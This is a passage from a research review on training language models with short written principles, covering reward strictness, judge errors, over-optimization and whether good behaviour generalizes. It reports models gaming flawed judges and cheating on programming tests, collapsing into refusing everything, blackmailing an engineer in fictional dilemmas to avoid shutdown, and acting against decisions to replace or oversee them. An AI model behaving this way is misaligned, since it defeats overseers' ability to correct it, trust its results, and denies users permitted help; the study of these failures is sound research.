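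With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, the models learned to decline most of the hard puzzles and few of the easy ones, and wrong answers fell below 2%. With a penalty of 10, the model declined 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80, but only 10% of them by step 300. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up declining everything.

That last result was a failure even by the reward used to train the model. Declining everything earns 0, but the model trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.559 when the researchers scored it with a penalty of 20. A much better policy was therefore attainable, but the stricter training did not produce it.

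This is some evidence that demanding more makes training less stable, but λ also changes the size of the updates, which could itself cause instability. Mohamadi and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation of the scores, so a penalty of 20 produces much larger updates than a penalty of 1.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, come closer to separating the standard from the size of the updates. Their prompts state a required accuracy p, and a wrong answer costs p / (1 − p). The cost is 1 at p = 0.5, 9 at p = 0.9 and 99 at p = 0.99. To keep the strictest prompts from dominating the updates, they multiplied all the rewards for a prompt by (1 − p)^b. If q is the model's chance of being right, the expected reward for answering becomes

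(1 − p)^(b−1) · (q − p)

This is positive exactly when q exceeds p, whatever the value of b. Changing b therefore changes the size of the updates but not the standard. With b = 0, the model soon learned to decline more often when p was higher, but its rate of declining swung sharply during training. With b = 1, it barely learned to distinguish between the standards. Raising b gradually from 0 to 1 gave the best balance. With this schedule, as p rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the 4-billion-parameter model declined rose from 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 68% to 81%.

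The sharp swings therefore came at least partly from the scale of the reward. A more demanding sentence doesn't increase that scale, because a judge scores from 1 to 10 whether the sentence is "be a saint" or "be decent". So the collapse at a penalty of 20 is weak evidence about how a stricter sentence would affect training.

### When few answers qualify

Suppose a judge can only pass or fail each answer, and each answer has a chance p of passing. With GRPO, a group of eight answers teaches the policy something only if it contains at least one pass and one failure. If the answers are independent, the chance of such a mixed group is

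1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

| Chance that an answer passes | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|
| 98% | 15% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 2% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

The table is symmetrical, so a very lenient ideal wastes as many groups as a very strict one. If 98% of answers already count as decent, "be decent" provides as little training signal per group as an ideal that only 2% of answers meet. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes training stalling in the same way on mathematics problems that a model nearly always solves.

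Sampling more answers per prompt helps with strict ideals. At a pass rate of 2%, a group of 64 contains both passing and failing answers about 73% of the time, but it takes eight times as much compute to generate as a group of eight.

When p is 2%, about 93% of the mixed groups contain just one pass. In those groups, the policy learns what a good answer looks like from a single example, including that example's accidental features. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that with k passes among G answers, the update direction has variance Σ₁/k + Σ₀/(G − k), where Σ₁ and Σ₀ describe how much passing and failing answers vary. If they vary equally, the variance is 2.3 times as large with one pass in eight as with four.

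The number of useful groups also becomes less predictable. In a batch of 64 prompts, a pass rate of 50% yields 63 or 64 mixed groups almost every time. A pass rate of 2% yields between 9 and 10 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. *GHPO* (2025) identifies such fluctuation as a cause of unstable training. It reports that a 7-billion-parameter model failed to solve 52% of about 900,000 competition problems, so more than half of them would probably produce no update.

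Measurements from mathematics fit this account. In *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), the model improved by 0.16 to 0.18 between visits on problems it had solved in one to six of eight attempts, but by only 0.05 and 0.02 on those at the two extremes. *POPE* (2026) describes a vicious circle in which a model gets better at easy problems and stops learning on hard ones. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 across checkpoints between a model's performance and the share of problems it failed on every attempt. This is weaker evidence, since a better model naturally fails every attempt on fewer problems.

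A training run can be stable without improving. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained to repair software, where only about 5% of attempts passed any test. After several fixes the run no longer collapsed, but its average reward stayed flat at about 0.18 and the model gained no new ability to fix bugs. The training set was also very small, at about 280 tasks. A steadier optimizer would not solve this problem, because it cannot supply successes that the policy never produces.

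A judge that scores from 1 to 10 avoids much of this problem. Even if none of eight answers is saintly, the judge could give the kindest a 4 and the rest a 2 or a 3. But the scores may then crowd together at the bottom of the scale and differ mostly because of noise.

### Mistaken passes

A strict ideal also makes the judge's mistakes matter more. Suppose 2% of answers qualify, and the judge passes all of them but also wrongly passes 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 answers, it correctly passes 20 and wrongly passes 49, so 71% of the rewarded answers don't qualify. With the same judge, that share would be only about 5% if half of the answers qualified.

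These mistakes also make good answers look more common than they are. The apparent pass rate is 6.9% instead of 2%, so 44% of groups are mixed instead of 15%. A developer who watched only the share of mixed groups would think training was going better than it was.

But training need not fail when most rewards are mistaken. An answer that meets the ideal is still 20 times as likely to pass as one that doesn't, so if the mistakes are random, the average update moves the model in the right direction. The usual measure here is Youden's index, the rate at which a judge passes good answers minus the rate at which it passes bad ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses it to study when noisy rewards make learning collapse. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, the theory predicts that noise slows learning while the index is above zero and makes it collapse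 only when the index is below zero. The judge in this example has an index of 0.95 under both the strict and the lenient ideal.

The strict ideal makes the reward noisier. The correlation between the judge's verdict and the truth falls from 0.95 when half of the answers qualify to 0.52 when 2% do. The policy can still learn, but it needs many more samples.

Experiments with programming tasks show how much random error in the reward a policy can tolerate. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best average test score was 0.892 when the researchers reversed 5% of passes and 5% of failures. It was still 0.878 when half of the failing programs received a pass, and fell to 0.781 only when half of the passes and half of the failures were reversed. Most of these figures come from a single run.

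Mistakes that the policy can learn to cause are much more dangerous. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled arithmetic experiment in which the checker passed any answer containing the word "python". The policy trained with this checker solved 0.6% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. With another checker, which passed any answer that began with "Certainly", the policy levelled off at 64.3%. The damage depended on how much the trick raised the chance of a pass, multiplied by how often the policy used it at the start of training.

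This suggests that demanding ideals may make a judge's flaws more rewarding to exploit. Suppose the judge in the example always passes answers that contain a particular reassuring phrase. The phrase raises the chance of a pass by about 48 percentage points if half of the answers truly qualify, and by 93 points if only 2% do. Exploiting the flaw is nearly twice as rewarding in the second case, while learning to write a truly good answer is harder. No experiment on written principles has tested this prediction.

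Policies also do not always learn to exploit natural flaws in a reward. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained three families of models on programming tests that let some faulty programs through, and the share of such programs did not grow in any family. However, in one run close to half of the undeserved reward went to real bugs, mostly on tasks that could be identified in advance. The average error rate can therefore be acceptable while the policy keeps learning the wrong thing on a few prompts.

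### When no answer is good enough

If an ideal has no upper limit, the judge has to keep ranking answers that are already very good. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the judge's errors matter most on those answers.

Their theorem describes each answer by its true quality r*, expressed as a rank between 0 and 1 among the starting policy's answers. The proxy reward is f(r*), which may put the answers in a different order but spreads its scores over the same range. If training reaches the best trade-off between proxy reward and a KL penalty of strength β, the policy's win rate against the starting policy is

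∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / (β (e^(1/β) − 1))

Here u is the proxy score, and f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of the answer that received it. The factor e^(u/β) gives high-scoring answers exponentially more weight. When β is 1, the top-scoring 10% of answers carry about 15% of the total weight. When β is 0.1, they carry 63%, and the lowest-scoring half carries less than 1%.

Three imaginary judges show the effect:

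| Judge | Win rate at β = 0.1 | Win rate as β approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks every answer correctly | 90% | 100% |
| Ranks the worst fifth in reverse order | 90% | 100% |
| Ranks the best fifth in reverse order | 85% | 80% |

The KL divergence depends only on β, so all three policies have moved equally far from the starting policy. The third judge leads to over-optimization even though it ranks four-fifths of the answers perfectly. More optimization eventually makes the policy worse, because the policy settles on the worst answers in the top fifth.

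The theorem assumes the proxy depends only on true quality. A real judge can give different scores to two equally good answers because one of them flatters the reader, and the theorem doesn't cover that kind of error. It also describes the ideal end point of training, so it doesn't predict how a particular GRPO run will get there.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether better discrimination among good answers delays over-optimization. For each of 5,000 prompts per dataset, GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric. It then compared two strong answers and changed the rubric to capture the difference between them. In one medical example, two answers had tied until a new criterion asked whether the response called for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on rubrics refined in different ways:

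| Rubric | Win rate, general prompts | Win rate, medical prompts | Accuracy among strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 40.3% |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% | 42.2% |
| Refined with one pair of better answers | 36.8% | 26.5% | 45.8% |
| Refined with four pairs of better answers | 38.7% | 31.4% | 49.2% |
| Refined with four pairs of better, more varied answers | 39.7% | 34.4% | 47.9% |

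The accuracies are low partly because ties counted as errors. In longer medical training runs, policies trained on the original rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, began to lose quality after about 60 steps. With the more thoroughly refined and varied rubrics, the decline began after about 160 steps. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the final answers, so part of the improvement may reflect its own preferences. However, scores on HealthBench also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351.

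These results count against the simple claim that more demanding ideals make training less stable. The refined rubrics were both more demanding and more specific than the originals, and training with them stayed stable for longer. Because both things changed, the experiment cannot show that the higher demands helped. It does show that a higher standard need not make training less stable if it helps the judge recognize the better of two good answers. "Be a saint" raises the standard without helping the judge do this.

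If a judge can't rank the best answers reliably, a developer can stop rewarding the differences between them. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), a lower ceiling on the reward reduced hacking and made training more stable. For a one-sentence principle, this could mean giving the same reward to every answer that scores 8 or more. The model would then have no incentive to exploit the judge's errors above that score, but it would also miss some real improvements.

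### When the target is far away

A rough calculation shows how far a policy must move to meet a strict ideal. If a share p of its current answers meets the ideal, and it learns to write only those answers in their existing proportions, its KL divergence from the starting policy is log(1/p). This is 0.7 when half of the answers meet the ideal, 3.9 when 2% do, and 13.8 when one in a million does. With a KL coefficient of 0.04, the penalty subtracts 0.16 from a reward of 1 in the 2% case and 0.55 in the one-in-a-million case.

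A policy therefore doesn't have to diverge very far from the starting model to meet an ideal that 2% of answers already satisfy. In the earlier worked example of over-optimization, quality peaked at a divergence of about 20. A real policy will diverge more than the minimum because it also learns habits unrelated to the ideal, but the rarity of satisfying answers doesn't by itself push the policy past that peak.

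Training may fail if the policy never satisfies the ideal. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tried four training methods on a path-finding problem that the starting model never solved. All four failed completely, even though two ran for about five times as long. All four succeeded on an easier version, which the model initially solved about 20% of the time.

Moral ideals may seem especially distant, since people disagree about what they require. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, examined what high-scoring moral answers look like. They used MoReBench, a collection of dilemmas with criteria written by people, and computed the reward as

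r = (weight of good criteria met / total weight of good criteria) − (weight of bad criteria met / total weight of bad criteria)

GPT-5 would have been too slow and expensive as a training judge, so the researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to imitate its verdicts. The smaller model's verdicts matched GPT-5's 87% of the time on practical dilemmas, but only 69% of the time on questions about particular ethical theories.

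The researchers expected that many different kinds of answer to moral questions would earn reward. This would suit FlowRL, a method that tries to produce answers in proportion to their reward instead of concentrating on the highest. The evidence did not support this. On practical dilemmas, DAPO, a reward-maximizing relative of GRPO, raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 0.37 to 0.67, while FlowRL raised it to 0.60. Ordinary GRPO, which also maximizes reward, reached only 0.54, so the result is evidence for DAPO more than for reward maximization in general.

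To find out why, Zhang and colleagues took 500 high-scoring answers to each of several questions and mapped them by meaning. In all six cases they show, the moral answers formed one tight cluster, while answers to mathematics problems spread over several. One dilemma concerns a fashion blogger who must praise a poor dress or lose career opportunities. Six answers from models trained with three different methods all described the situation, listed arguments for and against each option, and recommended an honest but constructive review and a private message to the brand.

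The study did not vary how demanding its rubrics were, so it gives no evidence about the effect of a stricter ideal. It does show that two models of modest size could learn to score much higher on moral criteria without any special method for preserving variety. If good moral answers are alike, training on a moral ideal should be easier than it sounds, because a policy has only one region to find. However, the rubric may have created the cluster of similar answers by rewarding one way of organizing an answer, the maps distort distances, and there were only six cases.

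### When the ideal competes with helpfulness

Suppose the principle is "never give advice that could harm anyone". Almost any advice about an elderly driver could harm someone, so perhaps 20% of real answers pass, while a refusal always does. The policy will learn to refuse. Under a more lenient principle, such as "avoid reckless advice", 95% of real answers might pass, so refusing would raise the pass rate by only 5 percentage points instead of 80.

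How demanding the principle is matters in this example because a refusal easily meets the strict standard. If the judge interpreted "do what's best for humanity" as a duty to help, it would fail most refusals no matter how demanding the principle was.

The logic puzzles had a precise standard, but the model could avoid the penalty of 20 in the same way, because refusing was always safe. Mohamadi and colleagues found a milder trade-off when they trained a larger model on mathematics with penalties up to 10. Wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.75%, and the model declined about 34% of problems. The training did not collapse, though whether the model declined too many problems depends on the use.

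### Raising the standard gradually

If too few answers qualify at first, a developer could begin with "be decent" and move to "be a saint" as the policy improves. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of this idea in *Toward Evaluative Thinking*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write essays, with a larger model as the judge. After every ten batches, another model read some of the essays and their scores, then rewrote the judge's instructions. The instructions became longer and stricter during training, and the judge gave the same essays lower scores under the later versions than under the early ones.

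GPT-4o compared the resulting essays. The Elo ratings come from a separate tournament for each size of judge, so only figures in the same column are comparable:

| Judge's instructions | 32-billion-parameter judge | 72-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten during training | 1168 | 1244 |
| Fixed, plain | 984 | 1111 |
| Fixed, written by experts | 1084 | 706 |
| No reinforcement learning | 794 | 889 |

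The gradually stricter instructions did best with both judges. With the experts' fixed instructions and the larger judge, the policy learned to write only a title, which often earned 4 or 5 points out of 5. It failed the same way in two repeats, though all three runs used the same random seed. Training with the same judge and the plain instructions produced a useful policy.

In that failure, the judge was giving high marks to essays that did not exist, so its standard had in practice become far too easy to meet. The failure therefore doesn't prove that a sophisticated standard is less stable. The rewritten instructions also helped by closing such loopholes when they appeared, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of raising the standard slowly. *EvoRS* (2026) makes a related argument that criteria should change during training because a reward is useful only while it distinguishes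 between the policy's current answers.

Partial credit is another remedy, but it must reward something the policy can already do. One method that failed on the path-finding problem was meant to give credit for progress, which it measured by whether further attempts from an intermediate point reached the goal. None did, so the method gave no credit. A judge's score out of 10 doesn't have this limitation, because the judge can reward a somewhat kinder answer even if the policy never produces an exceptionally kind one.

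A developer can also help the policy reach its first successes. In a simulation in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO solved 99.1% of easy problems and none of the hard ones. When the researchers gave the policy partial guidance and kept only the guided answers that passed a check, it solved 99.5% of the hard problems. An average of 7.4 accepted answers per run was enough, because the same difficult decisions came up in many problems. Real problems may share fewer of these decisions. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, a teacher's worked solutions raised success on the problems they covered from 12% to 59%, but did not help with similar problems.

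*Chasing the Tail* advised GPT-4.1 to write rubrics on which the model would fail about half of the criteria. A pass-or-fail judge also produces the most groups with both passes and failures when the pass rate is one half. A developer using a single-sentence principle could aim for the same rate by choosing suitable prompts, or by raising the pass mark on the judge's scale as the policy improves.

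### Is demandingness really to blame?

Any instability could come from vagueness instead, because the most demanding principles are often the vaguest. The judges in the earlier study of legal interpretation disagreed widely about "humanity's benefit", and such disagreement adds noise however demanding the principle is. *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* reports that criteria written for each question can make a judge with only 0.6 billion parameters useful for training. This suggests that a vague principle may keep even a strong judge from scoring as well as it could.

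A strict standard can cause trouble even when it isn't vague, especially when the policy almost never succeeds or when errors carry a huge penalty. The rules of the logic puzzles and the software tests were precise, and a program checked the results, yet one policy collapsed into refusing everything and another stopped learning.

So far, the failures of broad written principles are better explained by the lack of a counterweight, such as helpfulness data, than by how demanding the ideals are. Kundu and colleagues trained two policies on the same ideal of benefiting humanity. The policy trained on that ideal alone became evasive, while the one also trained on helpfulness data did not.

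The evidence best supports a narrow claim, that demanding ideals make learning slow and noisy when almost no answers meet a pass-or-fail judge's standard. A policy usually collapses or games the judge only when something else is also wrong, such as a flaw it can exploit, an easy way to refuse, or a reward with no limit.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

An experiment could use three vague sentences ("don't be monstrous", "be decent" and "be a saint") and three precise ones matched to them in difficulty. The precise sentences might require one practical suggestion, four suggestions with reasons, or ten suggestions, each with a reason, a cost and a risk. Before training, the researchers would adjust the wording until about 98% of the starting policy's answers passed the easiest sentence in each set, about 50% passed the middle one and about 2% passed the hardest. They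 would also check that several judges agreed much more often about the precise sentences than about the vague ones, and that agreement within each set was the same at every level of difficulty. Otherwise they could mistake an effect of vagueness for an effect of demandingness.

Training with and without a separate reward for helpfulness would give 12 combinations. Each would need about ten runs with different random seeds, because a single run could easily fail to show a collapse. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, 5 of 10 otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. The policy, judge, prompts and KL penalty should stay the same across all runs, and the rewards should cover the same range.

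The researchers could track KL divergence, the refusal rate, and the shares of tied pairs and uniform groups as defined in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. They would need to measure quality the same way for every policy. If outside graders judged one policy on whether it was saintly and another on whether it was merely decent, the policy trained on the stricter sentence would look worse even if its answers were better. Readers' preferences and counts of false claims and needless refusals would be fairer measures.

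If the demanding sentences did cause more trouble, four further changes could show why:

| Change to the training | Explanation supported if the trouble disappears |
|---|---|
| Use only prompts on which about half of the answers pass | Too few answers qualified |
| Give all answers above a high score the same reward | No answer was ever good enough |
| Start from a policy already trained on good examples, with prompts chosen to keep the pass rate at 2% | The target was too far away |
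| Add a reward for helpfulness where there was none | The ideal conflicted with helpfulness |

The third test keeps the pass rate at 2% because good examples would otherwise also make passes more common, and the result could not separate the effect of distance from that of rarity. If the vague sentences failed at every level of difficulty while the precise ones succeeded, vagueness would be the better explanation. If both sets failed only at the 2% pass rate and recovered once half of the answers passed, the cause would be how rarely the policy earned a reward, and a developer could keep the demanding sentence and change the prompts.

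## Does behaviour learned from a short principle carry over to new situations?

Developers cannot list every situation a model will meet, so they hope that training on some cases will improve its behaviour in others. A broad principle seems well suited to this because it applies to many situations. "Do what's best for humanity" applies to a programming task and to a question about an elderly driver, whereas a rubric about driving assessments applies only to the second. But a policy learns from particular answers and the rewards they earn, so training with a broad principle doesn't guarantee that what the policy learns will carry over to new situations.

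Kundu and colleagues showed that a preference model trained on the humanity principles could recognize harms those principles never named, but a model that recognizes harm may not avoid causing it. Most studies that tested trained policies in unfamiliar situations used detailed criteria or long constitutions. One used a constitution as short as "Be virtuous", but only in supervised training.

### Five per cent of good behaviour

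Researchers have found that training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, can also lead it to deceive people and give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. This effect is called emergent misalignment. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) tested whether good behaviour spreads in the same way.

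The researchers chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model write realistic conversations that test each trait in 12 domains, such as health, law and business. In one conversation, a user writing about turmeric as a treatment for Crohn's disease can't find a clinical trial that the model cited earlier. The researchers replaced 5% of an ordinary reinforcement learning mix with these conversations. They also trained a baseline model on the ordinary mix, using the same amount of computation.

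The reward used criteria for the trait written for each conversation, rather than a single sentence such as "be truthful". For the turmeric question, the criteria required the model to retract the unverifiable claim, avoid invented citations and offer only claims that the user could check. The study is therefore evidence about detailed rubrics used as a direct reward, not about a short principle.

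The trait-trained model beat the baseline on 44 of 53 independently built evaluations, which covered subjects including deception, cheating, safety and health advice. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. On the 16 evaluations that used data from real conversations with OpenAI's models, the average gain was only 3.6 points. The artificial tests may exaggerate the benefit, but the two groups of tests also cover different subjects, which could explain some of the gap.

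In a separate run, Jagadeesh and colleagues used only health conversations for the 5%. The resulting model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. A model trained on the traits without any health or science conversations also improved on health tests.

To check whether the conversations alone were responsible, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model trained with the trait reward improved significantly on seven, so the content of the reward mattered. This control is the closest the study comes to testing a broad, simple standard, but helpfulness is a different aim from honesty or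 human welfare. Measuring how much the detailed criteria contributed would have required another run in which the judge saw only one sentence about each trait.

Part of the improvement came from the trait-trained model refusing more often. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the tests where the researchers counted refusals, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. When they compared the two models only on prompts that neither had refused, the trait-trained model still scored an average of 0.110 higher across 20 evaluations, on a scale from 0 to 1.

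However, seven of those 20 evaluations measured traits the model had been trained on. Without them, the average gain is about 0.06. The gain is close to zero on a test of scheming and on a test of deception in the model's written reasoning. The result on cheating at programming is much stronger, with a gain of 0.218 on a test where refusals became rarer.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether the good behaviour would last when they told the models to act as a bad medical adviser. The baseline's average score on health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. An instruction to give careful medical advice helped both models about equally, so the trait-trained model had not simply become less responsive to instructions.

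They then trained models to give bad medical advice and looked for damage elsewhere:

| Test | Fall in score, model with no reinforcement learning | Fall in score, trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's published rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trait-trained model learned to give bad medical advice almost as thoroughly as the comparison model, but its answers on other subjects worsened much less. The comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, and the researchers acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning might make a model just as hard to corrupt. The paper's error bars show variation between test questions, not between repeated training runs.

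### Cases like the test, or reasons?

If training on health conversations reduces cheating at programming, the model must have learned something more general than how to answer health questions. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tried to teach this directly in *Teaching Claude Why*. They wanted to correct the behaviour of earlier Claude models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. Their experiments were based on Anthropic's long constitution rather than a short principle, and most used supervised training.

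They began by generating thousands of dilemmas like those in the test and training the model on answers in which it behaved well. Although every example showed the model resisting a similar temptation, the rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Other kinds of training data worked much better:

| Training data | Size in tokens | Bad behaviour in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
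| Dilemmas like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

The researchers added instructions to the prompt to get answers with more ethical reasoning, then removed those instructions before training. In these answers, the model discussed why the tempting action was wrong instead of just ignoring it. But the most effective instructions also told the model to be open about its actions and to leave final decisions to people, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of expressing better values.

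The last row of the table is the most relevant to generalization. In its training conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the model only gives advice. Training on them still improved the model's behaviour when it faced a dilemma itself and could act on its decision. The model also did better on a broader automated audit than models trained on dilemmas like those in the test.

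The advice was effective only after Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution. When the researchers skipped this last step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%, barely lower than with no added training. A developer could ask a model to rewrite the same answers to fit "do what's best for humanity", but the study did not try this. That model would have to supply the detail that the long constitution provides.

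Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on ordinary documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, a large set of these lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the researchers had not designed the stories to address blackmail. The benefit of the documents persisted when they gave a smaller model further reinforcement learning for harmlessness. They don't believe these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its later rewards encouraged cheating.

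Training on cases like the test also makes the test a poor warning of misbehaviour elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such cases, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on those cases.

Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests cover a limited set of failures and that they have no systematic evidence on whether the methods will work as well on more capable models. They also found signs of shallow learning. For example, after training on documents about the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believed than when asked what they themselves believed.

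### The same rules for different reasons

Khursheed and colleagues tested whether giving reasons for rules helps by writing three constitutions with the same five rules. The rules were to avoid serious harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six named cheeses to six others. The original model had neither of the last two preferences, so any change in them is easy to see.

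The first constitution gives no reasons for the rules. The second tells the model to follow them because the constitution assigns them. The third derives four of the rules from the fifth, loyalty to America. For example, it argues that honest AI gives Americans an advantage over foreign competitors, and that other countries will not use American AI if it helps people cause harm.

The model first trained on at least 13,000 synthetic documents that describe it as following its constitution. It then imitated suitable answers in the supervised stage described earlier. Finally, it went through 60 steps of GRPO, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. For each answer, the judge read the whole constitution, marked each rule as followed, broken or not applicable, and then decided whether the answer was helpful. When the constitution gave reasons and a user asked the model why it held a preference, the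 judge also checked that the model gave the right reason.

The models did learn the different reasons. After recommending the American company IBM over the Japanese company Fujitsu, the model with assigned rules gave its constitution as the reason, while the model with the American justification talked about American technology and security.

Before they were rewarded for breaking the rules, the models were not clearly safer than the original in dilemmas like those used by Kutasov and colleagues. The original model took a harmful action in 2.4% of cases, compared with 3.7% for the model with the American justification, 6.5% for the one with no reasons and 9.6% for the one with assigned rules. This order is slight evidence for giving a substantive reason, but the researchers trained only one model on each constitution.

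They then rewarded the models for breaking rules, by giving harmful answers in one experiment and by cheating at programming in another. The models learned to do both, and the justifications made little difference. All three models ended up giving harmful answers at about the same rate. In 92% of those cases, the reasoning before the answer included an argument that the rules did not apply to the request, and this was about as common for the model with the American justification as for the others.

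In the programming experiment, rewarding a rule in conversation did not teach the models to follow it while programming, where a different reward favoured breaking it. Khursheed and colleagues added questions about the constitution to the training, which made up about a quarter of each step and were graded by the same judge. Some of these questions were about not gaming a measure of success. The models learned to cheat at programming just as much as they did without the questions.

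Some effects of the earlier training did last. On short written tasks whose scoring rules are easy to exploit, such as a thank-you note scored by counting words like "grateful", the models still cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same programming training. They mostly kept their preference for the six cheeses, but their preference for America often weakened.

Training on a preference also had side effects. A judge flagged 40.5% of the answers from the model with the American justification as subtly misaligned when it was asked open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, compared with 1.0% for the original model. Most of the flagged answers were politically sensitive, and the researchers think the judge was too strict about patriotic ones. The model may also have just been following its constitution when it favoured America. Still, a developer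 who tested only the choice between companies would have missed this change.

Khursheed and colleagues contrast their findings with *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), in which Li, Wichers and colleagues trained models on documents about a written specification before the usual fine-tuning. Li and colleagues also found that explaining the values behind the rules, rather than stating the rules alone, made models less likely to reinterpret a rule to justify breaking it.

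Both studies can be right, because Li and colleagues used fixed tests, while Khursheed and colleagues also rewarded the models for breaking the rules. An explanation may help a model apply a rule to an unfamiliar case but give little protection when training repeatedly rewards breaking that rule. The quality of the explanation could matter too. "Avoid harm because it would damage America's reputation" gives an odd reason, and a model could easily fail to apply it to a request that will never become public.

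### Training a model to be virtuous

In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) ran the only test covered here of a constitution about one sentence long. They used only the supervised first stage of Constitutional AI, without reinforcement learning, so their results can't show whether a judge applying the same sentence would give a stable reward.

The researchers mainly compared two longer constitutions of ten articles each. Under the "virtuous" constitution, which draws on Aristotle's ethics, the model should judge instructions for itself, tell the truth, act justly and pursue its own excellence. Under the "subordinate" constitution, which draws on Aristotle's account of natural slavery, the model should accept human authority and leave the choice of goals to people. The researchers also used a generic constitution about being helpful and harmless.

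The constitutions often lead to the same action for different reasons. For example, models refused to explain how to steal a wallet when revising their answers under either the virtuous or the subordinate constitution. With the virtuous constitution, the model appealed to honesty, integrity and sound judgement, while with the subordinate one it described itself as an instrument under human authority.

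These differences carried over to questions about human control. The researchers trained versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model, on revised answers to ordinary harmful requests. They then asked each model whether it would say things like "I would benefit if others placed restrictions on my development". At every amount of training, the virtuous models gave the most answers that the researchers classed as risky, and the subordinate models gave the fewest. The constitutions differ in the behaviour they require as well as in their reasons, so this result doesn't conflict with the finding of Khursheed and colleagues.

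To test how much the ten articles mattered, Del Pinal and colleagues wrote a minimal version with ten sentences that all say roughly the same thing, such as "Be virtuous" and "Do what a virtuous person would do". Each time the model criticized and revised an answer, it was given one of these sentences at random. It therefore had to rely on what it had already learned about virtue. This resembles the assumption in Young's theory that a constitution draws on values learned in pretraining.

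The researchers tested this version on a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B. The control learned only from 1,000 ordinary helpful examples. The other models learned from the same kind of helpful examples and another 1,000 written under their constitution, half about ordinary harmful requests and half about power, oversight and similar subjects:

| Test | Control | Ten virtue articles | "Be virtuous" and paraphrases | Subordinate |
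|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the risky answer to statements about power, oversight and so on | 49.8% | 49.7% | 47.4% | 29.1% |
| Acts against a decision about its own role | 54.3% | 51.2% | 43.7% | 29.3% |
| Resists a user's pressure to give something up (1–10) | 4.83 | 5.95 | Not tested | 3.85 |
| Complies with harmful requests | 11.1% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 15.4% |
| Approves a harmful act in a simulated job | 17.5% | 8.5% | 8.7% | 63.0% |

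The short instruction worked as well as the ten articles on ordinary safety. The simulated jobs test transfer fairly well, because the model had to handle a workplace task instead of a direct question. Both virtue models approved a harmful act about half as often as the control. But the researchers did not train a Qwen model on the generic constitution, so any sensible instruction to revise harmful answers might have had the same effect.

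The short version also made the model less likely to resist decisions about its role, such as a plan to replace it or to require approval for its actions. It acted against 43.7% of them, compared with 51.2% under the ten articles, a statistically significant difference. In some scenarios, the judge used an earlier version of its instructions when evaluating the short constitution, but the gap also appears in groups of scenarios without this problem. The overall share of risky answers to statements did not differ significantly between the two versions, although there were differences on individual subjects. The model trained on the short version was less likely to reject deference to authority and more likely to say it wanted to improve itself.

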